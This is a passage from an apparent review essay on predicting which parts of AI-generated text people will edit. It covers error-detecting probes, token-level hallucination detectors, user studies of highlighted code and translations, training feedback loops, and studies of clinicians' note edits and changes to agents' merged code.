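| Skywork, an 8B reward model | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The outsider came within 0.03 of the insider without training on any of the 4B model's answers, and such training might have closed the gap. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that signs of error are intrinsic to the generation process, but a related model can evidently also detect most of them by reading the answer. They note that Gnosis transfers best between models with a similar style and is not suited to judging unrelated ones.

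### Activations just after the answer

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) points out, about work on "truth directions" in activations, that a model does not necessarily use a signal that a probe can read. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested both whether a probe could read a signal and whether the model used it. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer and asked it to say whether the answer was correct and to try again. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

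The researchers put a probe on the line break just after the answer, when the model has processed the whole answer but not yet the request to check it. They compared the probe with the best combination of outward signals, such as token probabilities, stated confidence and, for some predictions, whether the answer was correct. The table gives areas under the ROC curve.

| What is predicted | Outward signals | Probe after the answer |
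|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict on its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma's verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer is right, after a wrong first answer | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The verdict is Gemma's reply when asked about its answer. Gemma accepts 68% of wrong answers, so even a perfect predictor of the verdict would pass them. Only the last row uses actual correctness as its label, and there the probe does modestly better than chance, on 856 cases. The corresponding figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was higher, at 0.774, compared with 0.568 for outward signals.

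To test whether Gemma uses the signal, the researchers scrambled its representation of the answer. This nearly eliminated its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activations at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing them from an otherwise intact model had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

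Kumaran and colleagues did not give another model the same answers to check, so they did not test privileged access. One of their experiments suggests that the signal may not depend on Gemma having written the answer. When they replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one that it had not written, Gemma separated right from wrong more reliably than with its own answers, even when the replacement was plausible. The probe also predicted successful corrections better for the replaced answers, with areas of 0.81 to 0.86. In both cases, the researchers recorded the activations while Gemma reviewed a finished answer, so the signal could be a judgement that any knowledgeable reader would make.

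### Locating the fault

The detectors described so far score whole answers. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained TokenHD, a detector that gives each token a probability of being part of an error. TokenHD is designed to read only text, which makes it an outside model. For training, four other models marked the errors in about 49,000 mathematics solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers gave more weight to the models that marked errors more reliably. GPT-5 and o3 labeled the test data.

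On flawed solutions to MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, the 8B version reached a token-level F1 of 65%. The same model scored 49% before training, and o4-mini, the best of the four markers, scored 71%. A version with 0.6 billion parameters reached 64%. After training on mathematics alone, the 8B version scored 41% on code from LiveCodeBench, but adding code to its training raised this to 70%.

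Min and colleagues also tested whether the marks help a model correct itself. They told GPT-4o-mini that its solution was wrong and let it try up to three times to fix the solution, with different hints.

| Hint | Corrected on first attempt | Corrected within three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect tokens from TokenHD | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| Errors marked by GPT-5 and o3 | 14.4% | 20.3% |

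Min and colleagues emphasise that TokenHD reached 98% of the correction rate achieved with the reference marks, but GPT-4o-mini would have fixed most of those solutions without any marks. TokenHD's marks produced 88% as many extra corrections as the reference marks within three attempts, and about half as many on the first. These gains also involve few solutions. The published percentages are all consistent with a sample of 236 wrong solutions. If that was the sample, TokenHD's marks raised the number corrected from 40 to 47. Even with the reference marks, GPT-4o-mini failed to correct four in five solutions, so it usually could not repair a fault when shown where it was.

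In Samanta, Magesh and colleagues' *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model names the first wrong step in its failed solution and tries again from just before it. The researchers checked the steps OLMo-3-7B chose in its own code against Claude Opus 4.5's choices. About half of OLMo's choices fell at or before Claude's, which is a lenient standard because always naming the first step would meet it. At least one of four new attempts succeeded in 28.7% of these cases, compared with 16.3% of cases where OLMo chose a later step and so kept the error. OLMo's choices led to better training results than random ones, but the researchers did not compare them with choices by an outside model of similar size.

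### What a text-only predictor can teach

None of these studies used human edits as labels, and the ones that located faults inside an answer did not test whether the model had an advantage over an equally trained outsider.

| | Source of the labels | What gets a score | Outside model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Known answers | Whole answer | Yes, with the same training |
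| Ashuach and colleagues | Known answers | Whole answer, in advance | Yes, with the same training |
| Gnosis | Known answers | Whole answer | A smaller relative, with less training |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma's verdicts; known answers | Whole answer | No |
| TokenHD | Errors marked by other models | Each token | The detector is itself an outsider |
| Samanta and colleagues | Claude's choice of step | One step in a solution | Only as the reference |

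This evidence suggests that an outsider has most of the information that makes errors predictable, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a predictor of edits from text alone. Such a predictor could show readers where to look for errors, as TokenHD does, even if the model that wrote the text had no knowledge of itself.

A model could still acquire self-knowledge by training on the predictor's output, because self-knowledge in the sense used here doesn't require private information. The model can learn it from a record of its mistakes, as an outsider would. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also teach a model to base its self-reports on internal signals, but leaves open whether models have privileged access before such training.

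Training a model to match a text-only predictor does little to reward it for using information that is in its activations but not in the text. Suppose the model writes two similar sentences, one with a date it recalled and one with a date it guessed, and editors who check dates would change the first 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time. If such sentences are equally common and look alike, the predictor will give both a 30% probability of being edited. The model then gets the lowest penalty by answering 30% for both, even if its activations distinguish them. Training on the original edits would instead reward it for answering 10% and 50%. A predictor can label text that nobody has edited, but its labels leave out differences in error rate that the model might be able to detect and a reader could not see in the text.

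## Experiments in which people see the predictions

Researchers have highlighted predicted edits for programmers and translators to test whether the highlights help them correct errors. In these experiments, the highlights changed what people edited, which matters if a developer later uses those edits as training data.

### Thirty programmers and three flawed programs

Vasconcelos and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex, as of June 2022, write programs for tasks from the programming practice site LeetCode. They chose three tasks for which the program was helpful but wrong. Six programmers corrected each program using unit tests, and the share who changed a token served as that token's edit likelihood.

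Thirty other programmers then did all three tasks, each task under a different condition. In the first condition, the program had no highlights. In the second, highlights marked tokens that Codex had given a low generation probability. In the third, highlights marked tokens that at least four of the six earlier programmers had changed. The researchers set the cut-off for generation probability at 0.694 so that both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters. They randomised the order of the tasks and the pairing of tasks with conditions, and stopped each task after ten minutes.

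| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that survived | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens that survived | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Participants finished about a minute sooner with edit highlights than with generation-probability highlights (p = 0.003). They finished 40 seconds sooner than with no highlights, which is the more important comparison for deciding whether to show highlights at all, but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066). Both gains would probably have been larger without the time limit, which cut off far more people in the other two conditions. The differences in test results were not significant (p = 0.145), although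 edit highlights had the highest average on every task. Participants added significantly fewer characters with edit highlights than with no highlights.

Participants rated edit highlights 3.9 for usefulness on a seven-point scale and generation-probability highlights 2.9. Some explained the middling score by saying that a highlight showed them where to look but not whether to delete something, add to it or rewrite the line.

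### Why the two kinds of highlight fell in different places

In these programs, the low generation probabilities were mostly where the code could plausibly have continued in several ways, such as the start of a function or loop, a return statement, a comparison operator or a new variable name. Most of the code at those points was correct. One highlight fell on a comment that read "# Solution:".

The actual mistakes often had high probabilities. One task asked for a Python function that checks whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Codex wrote something close to Ruby, another programming language, with "end" after each block and lower-case "true" and "false". None of this runs in Python. But in a program that has started in Ruby, "end" is the correct way to close a block, so the model gave it a high probability. The generation-probability highlights did not mark these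 errors or the misspelled function name. The edit highlights marked all of them, because nobody could get the program to work without changing them. They also marked a block of unnecessary code.

In the Most Common Word task, the edit highlights marked only two places, and correcting both was the smallest change that made the program work. The generation-probability highlights marked one of those places, along with several pieces of correct code.

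### A best case for the edit model

The edit highlights had a large advantage because the researchers had already watched six people repair the same programs, which Vasconcelos and colleagues call a best case. The earlier experiments with generated code suggest that a predictor for new programs would do much worse, especially on unfamiliar kinds of code.

Even for the same programs, the edits of six people overestimated how often others would change the highlighted tokens. A token was highlighted only if at least 67% of the six had changed it, but later participants who worked without highlights changed only 46.5% of those tokens. The time limit probably explains part of the gap, because it left some programs half-corrected. Some of the gap is also expected from choosing the highest counts in a small sample, since some of those counts were high by luck.

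The study also used only three tasks, all short puzzles, and all participants worked for one large technology company. Four of them had less than a year's experience with Python, and they passed 8% of the unit tests on average, compared with 52% for those with more than five years. The study therefore can't show how highlights would affect beginners, or professionals working on a large codebase they know.

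An edit model can miss the same errors as the programmers whose edits it learned from. This happened in Base 7, a task to convert a number to base 7. Codex's program added an extra "0" to every result. The edit model highlighted only that "0", and deleting it made the program pass every unit test but left it wrong for one edge case that the tests did not cover. The six programmers who supplied the edits had used the same tests, which gave them no reason to fix that case. The fix also required new code, and the edit model could only highlight existing tokens.

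Three of the nine people who did this task with edit highlights submitted the faulty version, as did three of ten with generation-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. These numbers are too small to show that highlights caused the mistake. But among those who submitted the faulty version, the three with edit highlights took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for the two without highlights and 9.1 for the three with generation-probability highlights. The three with edit highlights might have trusted the highlight and stopped looking. Several participants said in interviews that they took unhighlighted code to be correct, and one said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted".

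### Professional translators with four kinds of draft

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 42 professional translators, half working into Italian and half into Dutch. The translators edited NLLB's translations of English social media posts and biomedical abstracts, which the earlier comparison of predictors also used.

Three translators per language first corrected the drafts on their own. The human-consensus highlights, which were based on these edits, marked text as a minor error if two of the three translators had changed it and as a major error if all three had. These highlights closely resemble the edit model in the programming study, since both are based on counts of what earlier editors changed in the same draft.

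Twelve more translators per language then did the main task, 325 segments containing about 6,800 English words. They worked under one of four conditions, with three people in each:

- no highlights
- human-consensus highlights
- supervised highlights, from the default labels of XCOMET
- unsupervised highlights, from the variance in NLLB's token probabilities under dropout

The researchers measured each translator's speed in a warm-up task and assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator to each condition. Afterwards, these translators all edited a few more texts without highlights. The remaining six translators per language marked the errors left in a sample of 148 segments.

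No kind of highlight consistently made people faster. Differences between individual editors affected speed far more. A statistical model of editing times explained 93% of the variation when it included the editor and the segment, and 41% without them. The paper also reports that highlights produced a significant gain in speed for Italian, but the published coefficients point to longer editing times, so that claim is doubtful.

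The effect of highlights on speed may depend on the type of text. On biomedical abstracts, two thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them than in the later task without them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, the same share were faster with highlights, by up to three times. The researchers suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase. However, the later task used different texts and few of them, with only 16 biomedical segments.

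### Planted errors and remaining errors

Before the main task, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the drafts. They removed a negation, swapped numbers, changed acronyms and replaced "phosphatase" with the name of a different enzyme. Professional translators corrected 44% of these errors without highlights and 60% to 63% with them. In the earlier formula, the detection rate d for these errors rose from 0.44 to about 0.6.

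Some of the improvement came on errors that were not highlighted. The human-consensus highlights missed one wrong acronym in both languages, but translators who had those highlights still corrected it 58% of the time, while nobody without highlights did. They may have been more alert, or a highlight elsewhere in the sentence may have drawn their attention to it. The opposite happened with a phrase that the researchers had added to another segment. XCOMET did not mark it in either language, and only three of the six translators who had XCOMET's highlights removed it, while all six without highlights did. With six people per condition, neither case is strong evidence, but the second is consistent with people reading unmarked text less carefully.

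The results are less favourable for ordinary errors than for planted ones. The table shows how many ordinary errors the annotators found in the 148 segments after editing, averaged over the three translators in each condition.

| | Italian, major | Italian, all | Dutch, major | Dutch, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 55 | 150 | 39 | 134 |
| No highlights | 19 | 98 | 24 | 101 |
| Human consensus | 6 | 44 | 32 | 120 |
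| Supervised | 28 | 99 | 30 | 134 |
| Unsupervised | 42 | 119 | 18 | 84 |

Human-consensus highlights were associated with far fewer errors in Italian but more in Dutch, and the pattern was reversed for unsupervised highlights. In both languages, translators who saw supervised highlights left more major errors than those who saw no highlights. No kind of highlight was associated with fewer errors in both languages, so the benefit for planted errors may not extend to the errors a translation model normally makes.

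Most of the translators did not like the highlights, which they found fairly accurate but not useful. Most said the highlights did not influence their editing or help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction", and some said they ended up ignoring them and checking every sentence. Only one person with human-consensus highlights said they made the work faster and easier. The results on the planted errors suggest that people may have gained more from the highlights than they noticed. Better predictions alone might not change their opinion, since they did not like highlights based on other professionals' edits any more than the automatic ones.

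### Readers who cannot judge the marked words

Programmers and translators can usually tell whether a highlighted passage is wrong, but the 73 participants in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) were English speakers who knew little Spanish. They had to decide whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass on to a neighbour, judging each one before and after seeing one of four kinds of feedback. Highlights from XCOMET were the only kind that did not significantly improve their decisions, and 65% of the decisions made with them were right. Participants did best, at 77%, with a table of questions about the text, answered once from the English original and once from the Spanish translated back into English. The table let them compare two answers in a language they knew, whereas the highlights marked Spanish words they could not read.

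Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people without medical jobs eight answers by GPT-4o-mini to difficult medical questions. One group saw the words shaded in red, with darker shades for words that had a lower generation probability. This group agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for a group that saw no sign of uncertainty. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Because half of the answers were wrong, the two effects cancelled out, and the groups answered about equally well (64.8% and 65.7% correct).

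So a display meant to encourage doubt made people agree more often, possibly because most of the text had little or no shading. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of particular passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted parts of a partly highlighted answer. The risk is greatest for false statements that a model repeats in every sample, because methods that compare samples, such as R-U-SURE, leave them unmarked.

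Villavicencio and colleagues also tried giving an uncertainty score for each step in the model's reasoning. People who saw these scores clicked on the links supplied for checking in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without scores. They may have felt that the scores made their own checking unnecessary. Neither of these studies used predicted edits, so they are better evidence about how people respond to highlights than about edit likelihood in particular.

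### Laying highlights over other people's edits

Translators in QE4PE often changed the highlighted text. Either they would have changed it anyway, or they changed it because it was highlighted. To separate these explanations, Sarti and colleagues used what they call projection, comparing the highlights shown to one group with the edits of translators who worked on the same segments without highlights. Those translators could not have been reacting to the highlights, so any match between highlights and edits must come from the text.

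The table shows this calculation for the human-consensus highlights. The counts are approximations derived from the published rates, and the columns headed "not shown" contain the projected figures.

| Per 1,000 characters | Italian, shown | Italian, not shown | Dutch, shown | Dutch, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 150 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Highlighted and changed | 56 | 27 | 52 | 56 |
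| Not highlighted but changed | 64 | 23 | 48 | 84 |
| **Total changed** | **120** | **50** | **100** | **140** |

In Italian, people who saw the highlights changed 37% of the highlighted characters (56 of 150), while people who did not changed 18% (27 of 150). Judging the highlights by the edits of people who saw them would therefore make them look about twice as precise as they were. The rate also roughly doubled for the other two kinds of highlight, from 14% to 28% for supervised highlights and from 11% to 25% for unsupervised ones.

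The Italian translators who saw highlights edited more overall, including much more of the unhighlighted text. Their edits were also less concentrated on the highlighted text. Highlighted characters were 4.6 times as likely to change as the rest when translators saw the highlights, compared with 6.0 times in the projection.

The Dutch figures are quite different. Translators who saw the highlights changed 26% of the highlighted text, about the same as the 28% changed by those who didn't, but they changed little more than half as much of the other text. Highlighted characters were therefore 4.3 times as likely to change as the rest, compared with 2.6 times in the projection. The highlights affected where the Dutch translators edited, apparently by drawing their attention away from the other text.

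The projected figures are also evidence that the highlights carried information. If the highlights had been placed at random, the translators who did not see them would have changed 6% of the highlighted characters in Italian and 16% in Dutch. For the three real kinds of highlight, the figures are 11% to 18% in Italian and 22% to 28% in Dutch.

Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the difference between the languages. A simpler explanation is that three people per condition are too few to average out individual differences. In the published breakdown by working speed, one Dutch translator without highlights changed 19% of the biomedical text and 32% of the social media text. The other two changed about 9% on average, close to the 9% to 11% in the groups with highlights. The first translator's edits were also unusually scattered, so this one person may account for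 much of the apparent Dutch effect. The Italian increase looks somewhat firmer, because all three translators without highlights changed less than the averages for the groups with highlights. But the earlier comparison of editors showed that people vary widely even without highlights, so chance differences between translators could explain some of that increase too.

Vasconcelos and colleagues made a similar comparison for code. Participants changed 64.7% of the tokens the edit model marked when they saw the highlights, and 46.5% of the same tokens when they did not. For tokens with a low generation probability, the figures were 26.1% and 23.2%. Highlights therefore had a large effect only where a change seemed reasonable, rather than leading people to edit whatever was marked.

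About 23% of the tokens had edit highlights, and the published averages imply that roughly 87% of the other tokens survived whether or not people saw the highlights. In this study, highlights apparently led people to edit the highlighted tokens more without editing the rest less. That differs from both the Italian and the Dutch results, so a developer can't correct for the effect of highlights by applying a standard factor.

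### When the edits become training data

If a company shows users predicted edits, records what they change and trains the next predictor on those records, that predictor will partly learn how seeing the predictions affected users' edits.

The rates from the programming study show how this could go wrong. A tool might highlight every token with a predicted edit likelihood above 0.5, and people might change a particular token 46.5% of the time without a highlight and 64.7% of the time with one. If the tool leaves the token unmarked, the recorded edit rate will be 0.465, and the next predictor will leave it unmarked too. If the tool once highlights it by mistake, the recorded rate will be 0.647, and later predictors will keep highlighting it, even though the token is no more likely to be wrong. As before, testing the predictor against new edits would not reveal the problem.

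Something like this appeared in the study itself. The edit model's predictions implied that people would change each marked token at least 67% of the time. People who saw no highlights changed these tokens far less often (46.5%), while people who saw the highlights changed them almost as often as predicted (64.7%).

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed the same problem in medicine. Suppose a risk score shows that a drug makes emergency admissions more likely, and doctors respond by taking patients off it. Researchers who then fit a new score to the recent records will underestimate the drug's danger. In the paper's model, a high score leads to more intervention, which lowers the risk and therefore the next score. Successive scores swing between too high and too low, and either settle or keep alternating between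 two values. Highlights on edits tend instead to raise the rate of the event they predict, so a mistaken highlight is more likely to persist than to reverse.

People may also read unhighlighted text less carefully, as the Dutch figures might suggest. If so, they will correct fewer of the errors that the predictor missed. The next predictor will then learn that such passages rarely need editing, and users will have even less reason to look at them. In the formula, d falls for the errors on which the predictor most needs more data.

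Highlights could make edits better labels if they led people to correct more errors without changing more correct text, because edit likelihood would then be closer to error probability. In QE4PE, the results for planted errors support this possibility, but the counts of errors left after editing do not. Italian translators with supervised highlights changed 16% of the text and left 28 major errors, while those without highlights changed 5% and left 19. Much of the additional editing must therefore have been something other than correcting major errors.

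Annotators' labels are open to the same influence. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) asked professional translators to mark errors in German translations. Unaided, they marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment. When they corrected marks already made by a GPT-4-based system, their final average was 1.63, close to the system's own 1.51. It is unclear which of the annotators' averages is more accurate, since unaided annotators may have missed errors and assisted ones may have accepted false alarms.

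Zouhar and colleagues checked for blind acceptance by inserting obvious nonsense that the system had not marked. Annotators who saw the system's marks caught it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those who did not, and then accepted fewer of the system's marks in the next document. The researchers conclude that automation bias was low, but they advise against using such labels to evaluate error detectors because the labels favour the detector that supplied the first marks. The same reasoning applies to training a detector on them.

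### Control groups that see no highlights

A developer can break the loop by showing no highlights to a randomly chosen group of users and training each new predictor only on their edits. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, make the formal case for this in medicine. In their example, doctors use a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, to help decide who should take aspirin. Doctors would treat a randomly chosen group of patients according to ordinary good practice, without calculating the score, and researchers would fit the next score to this group's records.

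They point out that using patients who received a score but no treatment is not enough. The equivalent mistake with highlights would be to train on unmarked passages in documents that contained highlights elsewhere. In both languages in QE4PE, translators who saw highlights edited the unmarked text at a different rate from those who did not. The control group should therefore see no highlights anywhere in a document. Assigning people instead of documents to the control group would be safer still, since someone who has used highlights for months may read differently even without them.

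People in the control group go without whatever help the highlights provide. On the planted errors, they would correct 44% instead of about 60%. A larger group gives a more accurate predictor but leaves more people without help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total loss can be kept proportional to N^(2/3), where N is the number of people. A service with a thousand times as many users would then have about a hundred times the loss, or a tenth as much per user. A control group is therefore easier to justify for large products than for small ones, and large products also need it more if most of their training data comes from people who see highlights.

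The control group would also let a developer measure the effect of the highlights by comparing edits to the same kinds of passage with and without them. Three translators per condition, or thirty programmers, were too few to measure this well in either study, but a developer whose product has many thousands of users could do it. The developer could also detect the pattern in the Dutch figures, where the effect appears only in the text without highlights.

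People in a control group edit without seeing the predictions, so the predictor can't influence their edits, but they still overlook errors. In QE4PE, translators who worked without highlights missed more than half of the planted errors. A developer would therefore still need the expert audit described earlier.

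## What edits record in deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, either researchers asked people to edit drafts or models wrote the repairs. In ordinary work, people have many more reasons to change a draft, and they often know things the model was not told. Researchers have studied large records of such edits to medical notes, to code after it joins a shared project, and to code during review, when colleagues examine a change to a program and ask for corrections.

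### Clinicians' edits to drafted notes

Many clinicians use software that records a conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 anonymised visits from one such product. The visits took place between 2023 and 2026 at several US institutions and covered more than 50 specialties. The researchers compared the draft and final versions of the section of the note that gives the diagnosis and treatment plan.

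A word-by-word comparison shows where a clinician made a change but not why. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o split each revision into atomic edits, each containing all the changes a clinician made for one reason. Correcting a drug's name in three places is one atomic edit, while fixing a dose and shortening the same sentence is two. GPT-4o also described the apparent reason for each edit, and the researchers looked for patterns in these descriptions.

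They used the patterns and earlier studies to build a taxonomy that classifies edits in three ways. A clinical edit changes the medical content of the note, while a non-clinical edit changes only its format, organisation or style. A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input explains it, and ungrounded if it depends on information or judgement from elsewhere. An edit is global if clinicians in general would want it, and personal if it reflects the preferences of one clinician or a small group. Clinical edits are also divided into five types by purpose.

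Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a cough. She says that she takes 20 mg of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and that her heart has been racing. The doctor says the cough might be pneumonia, orders an X-ray and tells her to stop taking ibuprofen. The edits in the table are invented.

| Type of edit | Draft | Revision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error correction | lisinopril 10 mg | lisinopril 20 mg | The patient said 20 mg |
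| Confidence-level adjustment | pneumonia | possible pneumonia | The doctor said "might" |
| Omission correction, grounded | – | stop ibuprofen | The doctor said so in the visit |
| Omission correction, ungrounded | – | high potassium | A blood test came back later |
| Specificity adjustment | racing heart | palpitations | This is the medical term |
| Condensation | The patient was cooperative. | – | The sentence is true but unnecessary |
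| Non-clinical, global | X-ray listed under blood pressure | X-ray listed under cough | Any reader would look for it there |
| Non-clinical, personal | follow-up | f/u | This doctor likes abbreviations |

The edits to the dose and the pneumonia diagnosis are the most relevant to self-knowledge because the draft conflicts with the conversation in both cases, so the model had the information it needed to get the passage right. The missing advice about ibuprofen is also a mistake, but the draft has no word that could be given an error probability. Jeong and colleagues' definition of a grounded edit also covers deletions explained by a lack of evidence. If the draft said "no known allergies" and nobody had mentioned allergies, deleting the phrase would be a grounded edit, and a model with self-knowledge should have doubted the phrase.

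"Racing heart" is an error only if the instructions asked for medical terms, and the sentence about cooperation is an error only if they asked for brevity, since neither is false. The misplaced X-ray is a fault in organisation that the model could have detected. The edits involving the blood test and the abbreviation don't reveal a mistake, because the model had no information about either.

An ungrounded edit can look exactly like a correction. If the X-ray later rules out pneumonia, the doctor might replace "possible pneumonia" with "bronchitis". Someone comparing the two versions of the note would think the draft had the wrong diagnosis, although it reported the conversation accurately. A developer has to keep the model's input with the edit to tell the difference.

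### How often clinicians add outside information

Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one ungrounded edit, which is one reason fine-tuning on raw edits could teach a model to make up details. A tagger built on GPT-5.5 flagged such edits in 57% of the notes. One of the researchers checked 20 cases and judged 80% of the flags correct, which gives the estimate of 0.57 × 0.80, or 45.6%.

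This estimate is rough. Sixteen correct flags out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The calculation also leaves out notes whose ungrounded edits the tagger missed. It counts a note with one ungrounded edit among thirty the same as a note whose edits are all ungrounded, so it does not show how many edit labels would be misleading.

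Simulated edits give some idea of how often clinical edits correct false statements. For a training experiment, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise hospital summaries drafted by three small open-weight models to match the content of summaries clinicians had written for the same patients. Corrections of factual errors made up 18% to 21% of the changes, depending on which model wrote the draft. Additions of missing information made up 29% to 39%, and most of the rest made a statement more specific or removed something unnecessary. Real clinicians, who are short of time, might make fewer additions.

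Sorting edits automatically is still difficult. On samples of the simulated edits, the tagger agreed with nurse practitioners 75% of the time about whether an edit was clinical. It agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether an edit to one model's drafts was grounded. It agreed with the nurse practitioners in 13 of 25 cases about whether an edit was global or personal, which is about what guessing would achieve. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16 of those 25. A developer could therefore remove many ungrounded edits from the training data, but would have trouble removing edits that reflect personal taste.

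Jeong and colleagues also describe several other 2026 studies of clinicians' edits. Most count edits across specialties and visit types and sort them by subject, such as medication, diagnosis or social history. Guo and colleagues' *What Do Clinicians Edit in Ambient AI-Drafted Clinical Documentation?* is one example. Garcia-Agundez and colleagues instead measure the distance between the draft and the final note, as a rough way to monitor whether clinicians are making important changes. Neither approach separates corrections from updates. A clinician might change a medication because the draft named the wrong drug or because the patient switched drugs after the visit.

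### Code after it joins a project

Coding agents are language models that can carry out programming tasks on their own. They submit code to shared software projects as pull requests, and the people who run a project merge the code if they accept the request. Anyone who later changes that code does so in a commit, which records the changes and a short message describing them.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether agents' code is disposable, meaning that developers merge it quickly and soon have to rewrite it. They followed 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects, tracking each line until someone changed it or 2025 ended. Every line had at least five months in which to change. When each pull request counted equally, 28.0% of the agents' lines had changed, compared with 34.5% of people's lines. The gap came mainly from GitHub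 Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The gap was not significant when every line counted equally, because a few very large pull requests then dominated the result.

The researchers also classified the commits that changed these lines, using keywords in the commit messages.

| Purpose of the commit | Changing agents' code | Changing people's code |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| New feature or other improvement | 38.3% | 35.4% |
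| Keeping up with other software | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Testing or security | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Unclear | 10.6% | 15.9% |

So at least half of the commits that changed agents' code had some purpose other than fixing a bug. Rahman and colleagues warn that the shares in the first row are not defect rates. A bug-fixing commit can change dozens of lines when only one was faulty, and the agent may not have written that line. An agent's line may also have been correct until someone changed another part of the program.

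Keywords are an unreliable guide to a commit's purpose. When the researchers let a keyword match part of a longer word, the share of commits labelled as testing or security for agents' code rose from 3.9% to 29.7%, mainly because "auth", short for authentication, also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to commit messages. A follow-up study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), compared similar keyword rules with one researcher's hand classification of 618 commits. Agreement was only 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three language models that read the whole commit reached 0.69 to 0.72, which is about how well two people agree.

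A stricter definition of a fix gives much smaller numbers. According to Rahman and colleagues, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's were fixed by a later pull request within 30 days. These figures don't conflict with the 35.6%, because they are shares of all pull requests, while the 35.6% is a share of the commits that changed something. But a developer who treated every changed line as an error would get a far higher error rate than one who counted only verified fixes.

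### Predicting which merged code will change

Rahman and colleagues next tried to predict, at merge time, whether a file that agents had worked on would change later. About 80% of the 6,661 files did. The best models that used the words in a file's code reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.70. A simple logistic regression that used only the file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months reached 0.78.

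The researchers also checked whether the word-based model could locate the changes. They scored each line by adding up how much its words contributed to the prediction for the file. Ranking lines by this score placed changed lines above unchanged ones with an area of 0.546, while ranking them by length gave 0.552. Among the 10% of lines with the highest scores in each file, 36.7% later changed, compared with 39.7% of the longest lines and 30.1% of lines picked at random.

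The probes on Qwen's activations ranked lines much better in the earlier experiments with generated code. They used richer information than word counts, so a better model might also do better on merged code. But the earlier labels came from small repairs to failing programs, whereas lines in an active project often change to meet new requirements that can't be inferred from the lines themselves.

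### What counts as a changed line

Results like these depend heavily on which events count as a change. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) followed 32.5 million lines of code in 120 TypeScript projects, without focusing on code written by agents. Half of the lines lasted less than 1.3 years when moving or rewriting a line counted as the end of it, and less than 3.0 years when only deletion counted.

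Gurov also trained the same kind of model to predict five different events, using only what was known when each line was written. The last column gives concordance, roughly the share of pairs of lines from the same project that the model orders correctly. Chance is 0.5.

| Event | Share of lines | Concordance within projects |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 59% | 0.57 |
| Any deletion | 40% | 0.54 |
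| Removal with the whole file or in a bulk edit | 31% | 0.55 |
| Revision in an edit affecting at most 20 lines of the file | 22% | 0.71 |
| Revision in an edit affecting at most 5 lines of the file | 12% | 0.76 |

When someone drops a feature, all of its lines disappear together, which is hard to predict from the text of a single line. Small revisions are more predictable, but a label that mixes them with bulk removals obscures how well the model predicts them. Rahman and colleagues counted any change, which may partly explain their weak results on individual lines. Gurov notes that this definition suits their question of how long code stays as written.

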